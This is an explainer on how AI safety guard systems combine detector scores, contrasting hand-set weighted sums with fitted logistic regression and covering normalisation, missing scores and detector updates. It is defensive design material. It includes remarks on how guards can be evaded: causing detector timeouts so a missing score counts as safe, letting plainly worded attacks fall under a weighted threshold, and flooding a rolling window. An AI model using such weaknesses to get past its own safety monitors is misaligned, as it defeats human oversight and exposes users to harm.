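# Combining Safety Detector Scores: Hand-Set Weighted Sums and Fitted Logistic Regression

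## How several detector scores become one decision

A guard system is software that screens an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions and allows or stops each one. It usually contains several detectors, each of which is a rule, classifier or model that scores one sign of risk. For example, one detector might check for known attack phrases, while another uses a small language model to rate how closely a request resembles one for bomb instructions. The guard can take only one action on each request, so it needs to combine the scores into one. A simple way is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. People can set the weights by hand or estimate them from examples already labelled harmful or harmless, for instance with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

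Companies use different terms. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison the benchmarking firm ran with NVIDIA, uses "guardrail model" for a single classifier and "guardrails" for the wider system of rules and filters. Some products screen only the user's prompt and others only the model's answer. Screening both helps because an innocent-looking prompt can still produce a harmful answer.

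*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's guard system, which is a typical arrangement. Some of its detectors assign a text to a category such as violence or self-harm. Others extract personal data, or match the text against copyrighted and proprietary sources. They all run at the same time, so the user waits only as long as the slowest one takes. A separate component, the policy manager, receives the detectors' findings and applies the customer's policy, for example by masking a phone number or showing a warning.

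### Why guards use several weak detectors

Using several detectors can catch attacks that one would miss. A list of attack phrases takes almost no compute but misses any paraphrase, while a classifier catches paraphrases but may miss the same request in an encoded form. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives this as design advice rather than a measured result: no single layer is enough, and each control should cover the failures of the others.

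Combining detectors can also reduce errors even when they all target the same harm, because one detector may be right where another is wrong. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested this at Anthropic on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its safeguards. One of their detectors was a linear probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and works on the protected model's internal activations. The others were separate language models of two sizes. The researchers set every threshold so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then counted the attacks that got through.

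The pair that let through the fewest harmful examples was the probe and the larger of the two external classifiers. Pairing the two external classifiers with each other helped only modestly, and their scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's. The researchers tuned the weights for each pair on the same test set they used to report the results, which makes every pair look slightly better than it is. But equal weights did almost as well for the best pair, so the tuning probably explains little of its lead.

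### How to measure a guard

A guard can miss harmful cases and flag harmless ones. The detection rate (called recall or true-positive rate in machine-learning papers) is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold, the combined score at or above which the guard flags a case. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them.

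Neither rate tells an operator how many alarms will be real. For that one needs the prevalence, the share of all traffic that is harmful. The share of flagged cases that are actually harmful is the precision, and it follows from the other three numbers:

precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Even if a guard's error rates stay the same, its precision falls as harmful requests become rarer. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In XSTest, one of the test sets that Artificial Analysis used, 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, so the guard's precision would be 97%. In ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% are toxic, and the precision would be 77%. In traffic with one harmful request per thousand, it would be 4%, or about 22 false alarms for every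 real catch.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector ranks cases without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A detector can have a high AUROC without detecting harm. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) gives the example of the CoSafe dataset, in which every conversation with accumulating risk has three user turns and every other conversation has one, so counting turns gives an AUROC of 1.0.

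The last measure is the log-odds, or logit, of a probability p, defined as the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has about 2.2, 0.99 has about 4.6, and 0.01 has about −4.6. Moving from 90% to 99% therefore takes slightly more evidence than moving from 50% to 90%, even though the gain in percentage points is much smaller. Logistic regression adds up evidence in log-odds.

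### The two formulas

| Hand-set weighted sum | Fitted logistic regression |
|---|---|
| s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ | p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ))) |

In both formulas, x₁ to xₙ are the normalised scores, which are the detectors' outputs converted to a shared scale, here 0 to 1. The w's are weights that people chose without fitting them to labelled examples. They often add up to 1, which keeps s between 0 and 1. The β's are the regression's coefficients, and b is its intercept, the log-odds when every normalised score is zero.

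The right-hand formula looks like a different kind of object, but rewriting it in log-odds removes most of the difference:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Logistic regression also uses a weighted sum. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), maps the total z to a value between 0 and 1 that always rises with z, and the intercept shifts z by the same amount for every request. Ranking requests by p therefore gives the same order, and the same AUROC, as ranking them by the sum of the β's times the scores.

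Applying the logistic function to a hand-set sum therefore doesn't change how requests are ranked, or any decision if the threshold is moved to match. But the resulting numbers are misleading if read as probabilities. A sum between 0 and 1 becomes a value between 0.50 and 0.73, so a request that every detector scored zero would seem to have a 50% chance of being harmful.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number also leaves the order unchanged, because only the ratios between weights affect it. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), a tool for finding poisoned entries in the databases that language models search, has default weights of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 2.5. It marks an item as high risk if its combined score falls in the top 1%. Dividing all five weights by 2.5 would not change any verdict.

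The two methods differ mainly in where the weights and intercept come from and in what the output means. In a hand-set sum, people choose each weight by judging how much that detector should count. The result, s, is an index without a unit, so 0.57 does not mean a 57% chance of harm. Fitting a logistic regression sets the coefficients and intercept together so that the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and the output, p, is an estimate of the chance of harm. Whether operators can rely on p as a probability depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *RouteScan* (2026), which uses logistic regression to detect harmful requests from a model's internal routing, treats the raw output as useful only for ranking. The output's absolute scale depends on the training data and the fitting settings, so a further step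 converts it into a risk score.

### Two requests, two orders

Suppose a guard system has four detectors: a pattern matcher P for known attack phrases, a classifier C, an encoding detector E for disguised text, and a topic sensitivity score S. The system is invented, as are the weights, coefficients and scores below. Request 1 could be a teacher quoting a famous attack phrase in a security lesson. Request 2 could be a paraphrased attack with part of its text encoded.

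| | Hand-set weight | Fitted coefficient | Request 1 | Request 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher P | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier C | 0.40 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Encoding detector E | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Topic sensitivity S | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Intercept | none | −6 | | |
| Hand-set sum s | | | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Regression probability p | | | 0.29 | 0.34 |

For request 1, the hand-set sum is 0.30 + 0.24 + 0 + 0.03 = 0.57. The regression's log-odds are −6 + 2 + 3 + 0 + 0.1 = −0.9, which correspond to a probability of 0.29. For request 2, the sum is 0 + 0.38 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.44. The log-odds are −6 + 0 + 4.75 + 0.6 + 0 = −0.65, which correspond to a probability of 0.34.

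With a threshold of 0.50 on the hand-set sum, the guard stops request 1 and lets request 2 through. With the same threshold on the regression, it would stop neither, and with a threshold of 0.30 it would stop only request 2. Changing the thresholds cannot reconcile the two methods, because the sum can flag request 2 only if it also flags request 1, while the regression can flag request 1 only if it also flags request 2.

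The two methods order the requests differently because the ratio between their weights differs. The classifier's weight is 1.33 times the pattern matcher's when set by hand and 2.5 times when fitted by the regression. Under the hand-set weights, request 1's phrase match therefore adds more than request 2's higher classifier and encoding scores (0.30 against 0.20). Under the fitted weights, it adds less (2 against 2.35). To find out which order is right, someone has to check what such requests turn out to be.

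### Weights in real guards

Some systems fall between hand-set weights and fitted regression. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) adds up three detector scores with adjustable weights, and sends a prompt to a human reviewer when the detectors disagree or the total is near the threshold. *NExT-Guard* (2026) weights each signal by how well it separates harmful from harmless text, so its weights come from data but are not estimated jointly by a regression.

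Anthropic's production guard uses both formulas. Its probe has the logistic form, with a learned intercept and learned weights on the model's activations. For the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates, Cunningham and colleagues use fixed weights, adding 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the external classifier's logit. In a month-long shadow deployment on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

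### Other ways to combine scores

Under an any-detector-fires rule, the guard acts when any score passes its own threshold. *PGuard* (2026) applies this rule across its risk categories. Under a maximum rule, the highest score becomes the combined score. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) does the same with verdicts, so one "block" overrides any number of "allows". Under a majority vote, the guard acts when more than half of the detectors flag the case. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with three small language models as judges.

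These rules produce very different results. If three detectors each catch 70% of harmful cases and flag 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, acting when any of them fires catches 97% of harmful cases but also flags 27% of harmless ones. A majority vote catches 78% and flags 2.8%.

Real detectors share training data and blind spots, so the gains from voting are less dependable. Chen and colleagues compared trios of different models with three copies of one model, using a larger language model's labels as the reference. Mixing models changed the balance between detection and false positives but did not reliably improve it. On answers from GLM-4-9B-Chat, the typical mixed trio had a lower false-positive rate than the copies (3.5% against 5.4%) but also a lower detection rate (43.6% against 49.6%). On answers from Qwen3-14B, the mixed trio detected more harm but had a higher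 false-positive rate (10.8% against 4.8%).

The main argument against a weighted sum is that one strong signal can have too little effect on the total. In the invented guard above, a score of 1 from the encoding detector adds only 0.15, and no detector can reach the threshold of 0.50 alone. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) objects similarly to averaging risk over the turns of a conversation, since a weighted average can never exceed its highest term. Its alternative starts with the riskiest turn's score and adds to it for persistence and variety of attack. This method caught 90.8% of 588 attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.20%, although the attacks and the harmless conversations came from different datasets, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

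Sums tolerate noisy detectors well. *Performance-Agnostic Fusion of Probabilistic Classifier Outputs* (2020), which concerns classifiers in general and not AI guards, cites a comparison by Kittler and colleagues of rules for combining classifiers whose individual performance is unknown. The plain sum performed best, which they attributed to its lower sensitivity to errors in any one classifier's output.

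## Putting the scores on a common scale

Both formulas take normalised scores as input, but detectors rarely produce them. A pattern matcher might return 0 or 1, a classifier a probability, and an anomaly detector a distance with no upper limit. Some scores also fall as risk rises, such as a measure of how closely a request resembles safe ones, and the guard has to reverse these before adding the scores up.

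### Scaling is hidden weighting

A detector affects the ranking only through differences between the scores it gives to requests. If it gives every request 0.7, it adds the same amount to every sum and leaves the ranking unchanged, however large its weight. Its influence depends on its effective weight, which is its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores.

Suppose two detectors have the same weight w and uncorrelated scores, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.03. The variance of their weighted sum is 0.09w² + 0.0009w², so the first detector contributes 100 times as much variance as the second and almost entirely determines the ranking. The second detector would need ten times the weight of the first to have the same influence.

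In *Assessment of the Effectiveness of Seven Biometric Feature Normalization Techniques*, Friedman and Komogortsev (2019) discuss measurements used to identify people by their eye movements. They argue that a measurement's variance has nothing to do with its importance, so variance should not decide how much the measurement counts. They recommend first equalising the influence of the measurements and then weighting them.

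Equalising the spread can give too much influence to a detector that rarely fires. If a pattern matcher returns 1 for 1% of requests and 0 for the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so dividing by it raises the score for a match from 1 to about 10. If the matcher fires once in a thousand requests, the score for a match rises to about 32. Rarer matches get more influence whether or not they are reliable. For a yes-or-no detector, it is usually simpler to keep the 0 and 1 and use the weight to set how much a match counts.

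### Why a regression is less sensitive to scale

Suppose a team replaces a score x with x′ = (x − m)/k, where m and k are constants. Since x = kx′ + m, the detector's term in the regression becomes:

βx = (βk)x′ + βm

Refitting a regression to the new scores can multiply the detector's coefficient by k and add βm to the intercept, which leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A hand-set sum has no refitting step, so keeping the same weight after the rescaling changes the detector's influence by a factor of k.

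A regularised regression, which penalises large coefficients to avoid overfitting, is also sensitive to scale. A coefficient of 5 on a score from 0 to 1 is equivalent to 0.05 on the same score recorded from 0 to 100. If the penalty is on squared coefficients, it is 25 on the first scale and 0.0025 on the second, so the fit shrinks the detector's influence much more on the first. Without regularisation, rescaling a score linearly leaves the fitted probabilities unchanged, but converting it to ranks or log-odds can change them because those conversions are nonlinear.

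### Five methods

The table shows each method's formula and, where it applies, its effect on four outputs from one detector: 2, 3, 4 and 100.

| Method | Formula | 2, 3, 4 and 100 become |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 1 |
| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | −0.60, −0.58, −0.55, 1.73 |
| Median and spread | (x − median) / MAD | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 96.5 |
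| Quantile | share of reference scores at or below x | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 |
| Log-odds | ln(x / (1 − x)) | needs a probability |

Min-max scaling suits detectors whose score limits are known in advance, such as a language model that rates risk from 1 to 10. When the limits come from data, one extreme value sets the scale for all the others. Here the 100 reduces the value 4 to 0.02, so the scaled scores of ordinary requests barely differ. Later scores can also fall outside the observed range, so the guard has to clip them to 0 or 1.

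Z-scores work best when the raw scores cluster around a typical value without long tails. Z-scores have no fixed range, and an outlier distorts both the mean and the standard deviation used to compute them. *Align Before You Combine* (2026), which combines scorers without labelled answers, computes both on a calibration set, stores them, and averages the resulting z-scores. It drops any scorer with zero variance, since identical scores can't separate one case from another.

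Robust scaling replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median. This suits security work because attacks are often outliers. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* uses it because a poisoned entry may turn up in 20–50% of searches, against 2–5% for a normal document, and would distort an ordinary mean. But if more than half of a detector's scores are identical, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. If they are nearly identical, the MAD is tiny and the scaled scores become very large.

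Quantile scaling replaces a score with its position among reference scores. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), an intrusion detector, takes the reference scores from benign data, so 0.99 means "higher than 99% of harmless cases" for every detector. Outliers don't distort this scale, but it loses the distances between scores. If 3, 4 and 100 are consecutive reference scores, the step from 4 to 100 becomes the same size as the step from 3 to 4, and every score above the highest reference value becomes 1. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026), which looks for anomalies in images, preserves relative distances by dividing each score by the 99th percentile of scores on normal images. A value of 1 then means the 99th percentile for every detector, and stronger anomalies can still score 2 or 5.

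Research on document search gives some guidance on whether to keep the distances between scores or only their ranks. According to *The Fusion Tax* (2026), combining scores works better than combining ranks when the scores can share a scale and one component is reliably stronger, because the sum preserves how confident that component is. Combining ranks is safer when the scores are not comparable or the components are about equally good.

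Log-odds suit detectors that output probabilities, many of which bunch up near 0 or 1. The guide to OpenAI's *Moderation* service, which scores text and images for harmful content, gives an example response for a frame from a war film. The scores run from 0.00000007 for self-harm instructions (−16.4 in log-odds) to 0.86 for violence (1.8), with harassment at 0.0012 (−6.8). In log-odds, the gap between self-harm instructions and harassment is larger than the gap between harassment and violence, although both of the lower scores mean "almost certainly not". Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 also have infinite log-odds. Limiting probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 before converting them solves both problems by keeping the log-odds between −6.9 and 6.9.

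### A comparison from biometrics

Jain, Nandakumar and Ross (2005), in *Score normalization in multimodal biometric systems*, compared scaling methods on face, fingerprint and hand-geometry scores from 100 users. They measured the share of genuine attempts each system accepted when it also accepted 0.1% of impostor attempts. The fingerprint matcher alone accepted 83.6%. Adding the three scores raised this to 98.6% with z-scores, 97.8% with min-max, and 98.5% with tanh scaling. Tanh scaling limits the influence of extreme values and maps scores to between 0 and 1.

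Scaling by median and MAD reached only 84.5%, barely better than fingerprints alone. Most impostor fingerprint scores were close to zero, so their MAD was very small, and dividing by it gave the fingerprint matcher nearly all the effective weight. A guard could easily have the same problem, because most of its traffic is harmless and many of its detectors return scores near zero.

The choice of scale mattered most under a maximum rule, which keeps only the largest score and so favors the detector with the largest numbers. Acceptance was 46.7% without rescaling, 67.0% with min-max and 92.1% with z-scores. The plain sum reached 98.3% without rescaling, with only the distance scores reversed, because the three matchers' raw scores were already comparable.

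The original data had no outliers, so the researchers added some. Adding one fingerprint score twice as high as the real maximum cut the recognition rate under min-max by 3–5%. Z-scores were also sensitive to outliers, and the researchers said a robust method such as tanh was needed. These results are for cooperative users of biometric scanners. Attackers who probe a guard can produce extreme scores on purpose, so sensitivity to outliers is more of a concern for guards.

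### Two designs from 2026

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *STARS*, score an AI agent's calls to installed tools before they run. One score rates what the tool could do in general, and the other rates how risky this particular call looks. The two are combined after quantile clipping, a version of min-max that uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of validation data in place of the minimum and maximum:

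scaled score = (score − 5th percentile) / (95th percentile − 5th percentile), limited to between 0 and 1

The default range is 0.1019 to 0.4019 for the tool score and 0 to 0.3202 for the call score, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Scaling turns a tool score of 0.25 into 0.49 and a call score of 0.20 into 0.62, which gives a combined score of 0.55. The same weights on the raw scores would give 0.23. Without scaling, even a call near the top of both ranges would score only about 0.37, well below the default blocking threshold of 0.70.

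Clipping stops a few extreme values from setting the scale, but it also removes differences among the riskiest calls: call scores of 0.33 and 0.90 both become 1. On a held-out set of 450 calls, 25 of the 45 calls with the highest combined scores were high-risk, compared with 24 of the top 45 by call score alone. This one-call difference reflects both the scaling and the weights.

*Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (Moran, 2026) ranks alerts from a network intrusion detector. One of its baselines min-max scales each alert's severity and the detector's confidence, then adds them with weights of 0.5 each. Severity typically runs from 5 to 10 with a variance of about 1.5, and confidence from 0.5 to 0.95 with a variance of about 0.03. Without scaling, severity would contribute about 50 times as much variance to the sum as confidence.

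Min-max scaling removes that imbalance but doesn't give the detectors equal influence, because scores with the same range can have very different spreads. Dividing each score's variance by the square of its range gives about 0.06 for severity and 0.15 for confidence, so confidence now contributes roughly 2.5 times as much variance. A team that wants equal weights to give equal influence should check the standard deviations after scaling.

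### When a detector returns no score

A guard still has to make a decision when a detector times out or fails. For example, the classifier in the previous section's invented guard might return no score. That classifier has a weight of 0.40, and the guard's stopping threshold is 0.50.

| Treatment of the missing classifier score | Request 1 (teacher) | Request 2 (disguised attack) |
|---|---|---|
| None missing | 0.57 | 0.44 |
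| Count it as 0 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Count it as 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Renormalise the other weights | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Counting a missing score as zero treats a detector's failure as evidence of safety. If attackers can cause a timeout, for instance with a very long input, they can lower their own risk score. With z-scores, zero instead stands for an average request. Moran suggests middle values as defaults, such as 0.5 for a missing confidence and 5 out of 10 for a missing severity.

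Renormalising means dividing the weighted sum of the remaining scores by the total of their weights, here 0.60. Zhang and colleagues normalise weights over the active signals within their call score. Renormalising keeps the total on its usual scale, but assumes the missing detector's score would have equalled the weighted average of the others. For request 2 that assumption is badly wrong, because the classifier provided most of the evidence.

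A regression can use a missing-value flag, an extra input that equals 1 when the detector failed and 0 otherwise. The missing score is set to zero, and the flag's coefficient reflects how risky requests with a failed detector were in the training data. Estimating the coefficient requires labelled examples of failures, and the estimate will be misleading if attackers start causing timeouts that used to happen only by accident. When the missing detector carries as much weight as this classifier, retrying the request or sending it to a reviewer is safer than any of these substitutes.

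The guard also has to detect missing scores. If a moderation step fails while OpenAI's service is checking a generated response, the result can contain an error instead of scores. But an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in every category that supports only text, such as harassment, even though the service did not check it for those categories. A separate field lists the input types used for each score, and the list is empty for any category the service did not assess.

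### When the supplier updates a detector

A detector's scale can change without any change to the guard. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced one such change, in which the new model's scores were calibrated to reflect how likely the content was to match a category. A score of 0.4 could therefore mean something different after the switch.

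Even a small shift in one detector's scores can reverse a decision. If an update lowered the classifier's score for request 1 from 0.60 to 0.40, the hand-set sum would fall from 0.57 to 0.49, and the guard would let the request through. A fitted regression has the same weakness because its coefficients stay fixed until someone refits it.

Recomputing the scaling constants can cancel out some changes in the scores. Moran multiplied every confidence score by 0.85 and found no change in any ranking, because the recomputed minimum and maximum shrank in proportion. Multiplying by 1.15 and capping the result at 1 reduced the weighted sum's ranking quality by 1.53%, because every confidence above 0.87 became 1. With stored constants, even multiplying by 0.85 would have changed the scaled scores.

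*Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (2026) allows scaling over all past scores or a rolling window of recent ones. A rolling window adapts faster, but a flood of attacks can make high scores look normal. For a guard with a fixed threshold, stored scaling constants that people update deliberately are easier to audit.

### Checks to run

Storing each detector's scaling constants with a version number, along with the version of the detector that produced the scores, lets whoever investigates a decision reproduce the combined score. If the supplier doesn't publish version numbers, the date can be used instead.

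The constants should be computed from training data only, then applied unchanged to test data and live traffic. Including test data leaks information about the test into the system and can make its results look better than they are. If half the training examples are attacks, the training scores will have a different mean and percentiles from those of live traffic, so it helps to take percentiles from harmless requests alone. A 99th percentile based on 1,000 such requests depends on the ten highest scores, and a larger sample gives a steadier estimate.

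Each week, the team should compare every detector's score distribution with the one used to compute its stored constants. Useful figures are the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles, the standard deviation, and the shares of missing scores, exact zeros and clipped values. The team should also run the same few hundred stored requests through every detector each week. If a detector's scores on these requests change, the detector itself has changed, and the team should recompute its constants and recheck the weights and threshold. If only the live distribution changes, the traffic has changed.

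## Setting the weights by hand

Once the scores share a scale, someone has to choose a weight for each detector. Without labelled examples to fit the weights, people set them all equal or base them on severity levels, expert judgement or their organisation's priorities. Many guards use more than one of these methods.

Equal weights are a natural starting point when nobody has a reason to prefer one detector. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes a guard product in which a second language model scores messages and actions against named criteria. For an agent's proposed tool call, the criteria are whether the call is within the application's scope and whether its arguments are safe, and each counts for 50 of the 100 points. Moran also gives severity and confidence equal weights by default, but calls the weights "ad hoc" because they don't reflect the organisation's attitude to risk.

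Cloudera's weights for user messages look more like expert judgement, though Cloudera doesn't explain them. Prompt injection, an attempt to override the system's instructions, has a weight of 40, jailbreaks 35 and staying on topic 25.

Other weights express priorities. *CART* (2026), a system that attacks language models to find their failures, ranks each failure by severity, blast radius (how far the harm spreads), reproducibility and confidence. It suggests that a consumer product might give more weight to severity and an enterprise system to blast radius. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) rates threats to agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Organisations can change its default weights or replace the formula to match their risk appetite. It also multiplies the scores of some attack types, using a factor of 1.20 for attacks that work through meaning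 rather than code. In its example, direct prompt injection has a weighted sum of 0.855, or 8.55 out of 10. Multiplying by 1.20 would raise this above 10, but the tool caps scores at 10, so threats with different sums can receive the same maximum score.

### Severity points in the OWASP Core Rule Set

The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a collection of rules for web application firewalls, which filter the traffic to and from websites. Each rule looks for one sign of an attack. CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* lists the points that a matching rule adds:

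| Severity | Points |
|---|---|
| Critical | 5 |
| Error | 4 |
| Warning | 3 |
| Notice | 2 |

The firewall runs the request rules, adds up the points for those that match, and blocks the request only if the total is at least 5. It scores the website's response separately, with a threshold of 4. Each total is a weighted sum in which each rule is a detector that returns 0 or 1, and its points are its weight.

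With the default threshold of 5, one critical match blocks a request, and so do a warning and a notice together. A threshold of 7 would require a critical match plus a smaller one, and 10 would require two critical matches or many smaller ones.

CRS advises against raising the threshold because it has many more rules for some attacks than for others. More than 50 rules look for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a request, so a real attack can easily score 15 or 20. A rare protocol attack might match only one rule and score 5. With a threshold of 10, the firewall would still stop the SQL injection but miss the protocol attack. The number of overlapping rules therefore acts as a hidden weight. An AI guard with three detectors for prompt injection and one for leaked personal data has the same imbalance, even if all four have equal weights.

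Cloudflare's *Concepts* describes a firewall that adds up rule scores in the same way but offers thresholds of 25, 40 and 60, with 40 as the default. If its rules carry CRS's default points, a request needs at least eight critical matches to reach 40 and five to reach 25. CRS says that defaults this high are "not a proper implementation" of its rules and will let attacks through. Cloudflare, however, warns that ordinary file uploads may trigger the rules at 25. Neither document gives detection or false-positive rates, so they don't show which default is better. CRS does accept high thresholds temporarily on new installations, where teams often start as high as 10,000 and lower the threshold as they remove false positives.

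### Two scores for AI security

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, assess skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an AI agent can install. A language model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, and the Skill Agentic Risk Score combines the ratings:

score = (2 × instruction risk + 1.5 × data sensitivity + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × blast radius + 2 × chaining) / 2.7

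Instruction risk is how easily outside text can redirect the skill, and chaining is how much more dangerous the skill becomes when combined with other skills. Dividing by 2.7 makes the maximum score 10. Scores from 4.0 up to 7.0 are in the suspicious band, and scores of 7.0 or higher are in the malicious band, but a final verdict of malicious also requires evidence from running the skill in an isolated environment.

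Hossain and colleagues give a weight of 2 to the dimensions they consider the main drivers of risk: hijacked instructions, blast radius and chaining. They give 1.5 to data sensitivity and irreversibility because these make an attack worse but don't provide a way to attack. A reviewer could object that blast radius should also get 1.5, since it too only makes an attack worse.

The weights have little effect on this score. Making them equal, while keeping the maximum at 10, could not change any skill's score by more than 0.67. Changing the language model has a much larger effect. Hossain and colleagues tried four models with the same formula, and the mean score ranged from 1.74 to 5.57. They report no tests of other weights in the main text or in the appendix that defines the score.

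*Adversarial Hubness Detector* gives a weight of 1.0 to how unusually often an item appears in search results. It gives 0.5 each to dominating one topic and to appearing in searches made in another medium, such as an image returned for text queries. It gives 0.3 to appearing across unrelated topics and 0.2 to continuing to appear when the queries change slightly. The paper doesn't explain these numbers.

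Its tests compare different sets of detectors but keep the weights fixed. In a collection of food images with ten planted items, the frequency score alone ranked eight of them in the top ten. Adding the detector for unrelated topics, with a weight of only 0.3, brought all ten into the top ten. The full configuration placed nine there. A difference of one item may be chance, but trying other weights could have shown whether the additional detectors pushed a planted item down the ranking.

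### What transparency offers

The usual argument for hand-set weights is that they are transparent. That covers several advantages, and some of them are stronger than others.

A team can deploy a guard with hand-set weights before anyone has labelled an example. A new product has no record of attacks against it, so its team can set the weights by judgement and collect labels while the guard runs.

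Each decision also splits into contributions that anyone can check by hand. The invented guard's total of 0.57 for request 1, the teacher's quotation, consists of 0.30 from the phrase match, 0.24 from the classifier and 0.03 from topic sensitivity. Without the phrase match, the total would be 0.27, below the threshold of 0.50, so the guard stopped the teacher because of the quotation. CRS allows a similar reconstruction, since a matching rule typically logs its ID and the matched text. The optional early blocking setting leaves gaps in that record because the firewall can stop a request before all the rules have run.

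A policy change is a visible, one-line edit to a configuration file. If the team lowers the pattern matcher's weight from 0.30 to 0.20, request 1 scores 0.47 and gets through. The team can recompute the totals for stored requests to see which other verdicts change.

Reviewers can also contest a weight without knowing any statistics. The objection to the weight for blast radius relies only on the formula and the stated reason for the weight. Similarly, CRS can criticise Cloudflare's thresholds because Cloudflare publishes them.

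A fitted regression shares most of these advantages. Its log-odds also split into one contribution per detector, plus the intercept, and these are just as easy to check. The coefficients can go in the same configuration file, and a team can learn a short table of whole-number points from data, as a later section explains. In both methods, the split shows how much the classifier's score added to the total, but not why the classifier gave the request 0.60.

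Logistic regression needs labels, and its coefficients are the ones that fit those labels best, so there is no human reason for each one. Hand-set weights can offer such reasons, but only if someone writes them down, as Hossain and colleagues did and Cloudera did not.

### Severity and strength of evidence

A detector's weight should reflect how strongly its signal indicates that a request is harmful, which depends on how often the detector fires on harmful and harmless requests. People often justify a large weight by the severity of the harm the detector looks for, but severity is the wrong kind of reason for detection.

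For example, compare two invented detectors, one for bioweapon requests and one for known scam links:

| | Bioweapon detector | Scam-link matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 0.1% |
| Detection rate / false-positive rate | 30 | 600 |
| Prevalence of the harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.3% | 86% |

A severity scale like CRS's might give the bioweapon detector 5 points and the scam-link matcher 2, even though 997 of every 1,000 bioweapon flags are wrong. A scam-link flag is stronger evidence of its harm than a bioweapon flag is. Each flag raises the log-odds of the harm in question by the logarithm of the ratio in the third row, which is 3.4 for bioweapons and 6.4 for scam links.

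Severity should instead affect what the guard does with the evidence. If missing a harmful request is k times as bad as stopping a harmless one, the guard should stop a request when its probability of harm is at least 1/(1 + k), which is 1% when k = 99. With only the bioweapon flag, the probability is 0.3%, so the guard should stop the request only if k is above about 330. For a smaller k, the team can send flagged requests to a slower and more accurate check.

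CRS handles unreliable rules by sorting rules into four "paranoia levels". Rules at higher levels are more aggressive and may block more legitimate traffic. Cloudflare enables only the first level by default, so a rule that often misfires can stay off. Once enabled, though, it adds as many points as a reliable rule of the same severity.

Confusing severity with evidence is also a risk for the Skill Agentic Risk Score, because its dimensions mostly describe how much damage a skill could do or how easily someone could abuse it. A legitimate payment tool might get 3 for data sensitivity, 3 for irreversibility, 2 for blast radius, 2 for chaining and 1 for instruction risk, which would give it a score of 7.04, in the malicious band. The 22 harmless skills in the benchmark averaged only 0.14 out of 3 for irreversibility, so the benchmark barely tests the score on legitimate tools like this one.

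Weighting by severity makes more sense once a system has found a failure and people have to decide what to fix first. *CART* works this way, giving every non-failure a score of 0. But it adds confidence to severity, as Moran's baseline does, so a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. In Moran's formula, an alert with a scaled severity of 1.0 and a scaled confidence of 0.1 scores 0.55, while an alert with 0.5 for both scores 0.50. If the scaled confidence were a probability and the scaled severity a measure of harm, multiplying them would give the expected harm. Here the products are 0.10 and 0.25, so the second alert would rank first.

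### When low scores cancel out a high one

Decision researchers use the term compensation when low scores on some measures offset a high score on another. Because of compensation, no detector in the invented guard can reach the threshold of 0.50 alone. The classifier has the largest weight but adds at most 0.40, so the other detectors must add the remaining 0.10, for instance through an encoding score of at least 0.67. A plainly worded attack that uses no known phrase and no sensitive topic will therefore get through, however high the classifier scores it.

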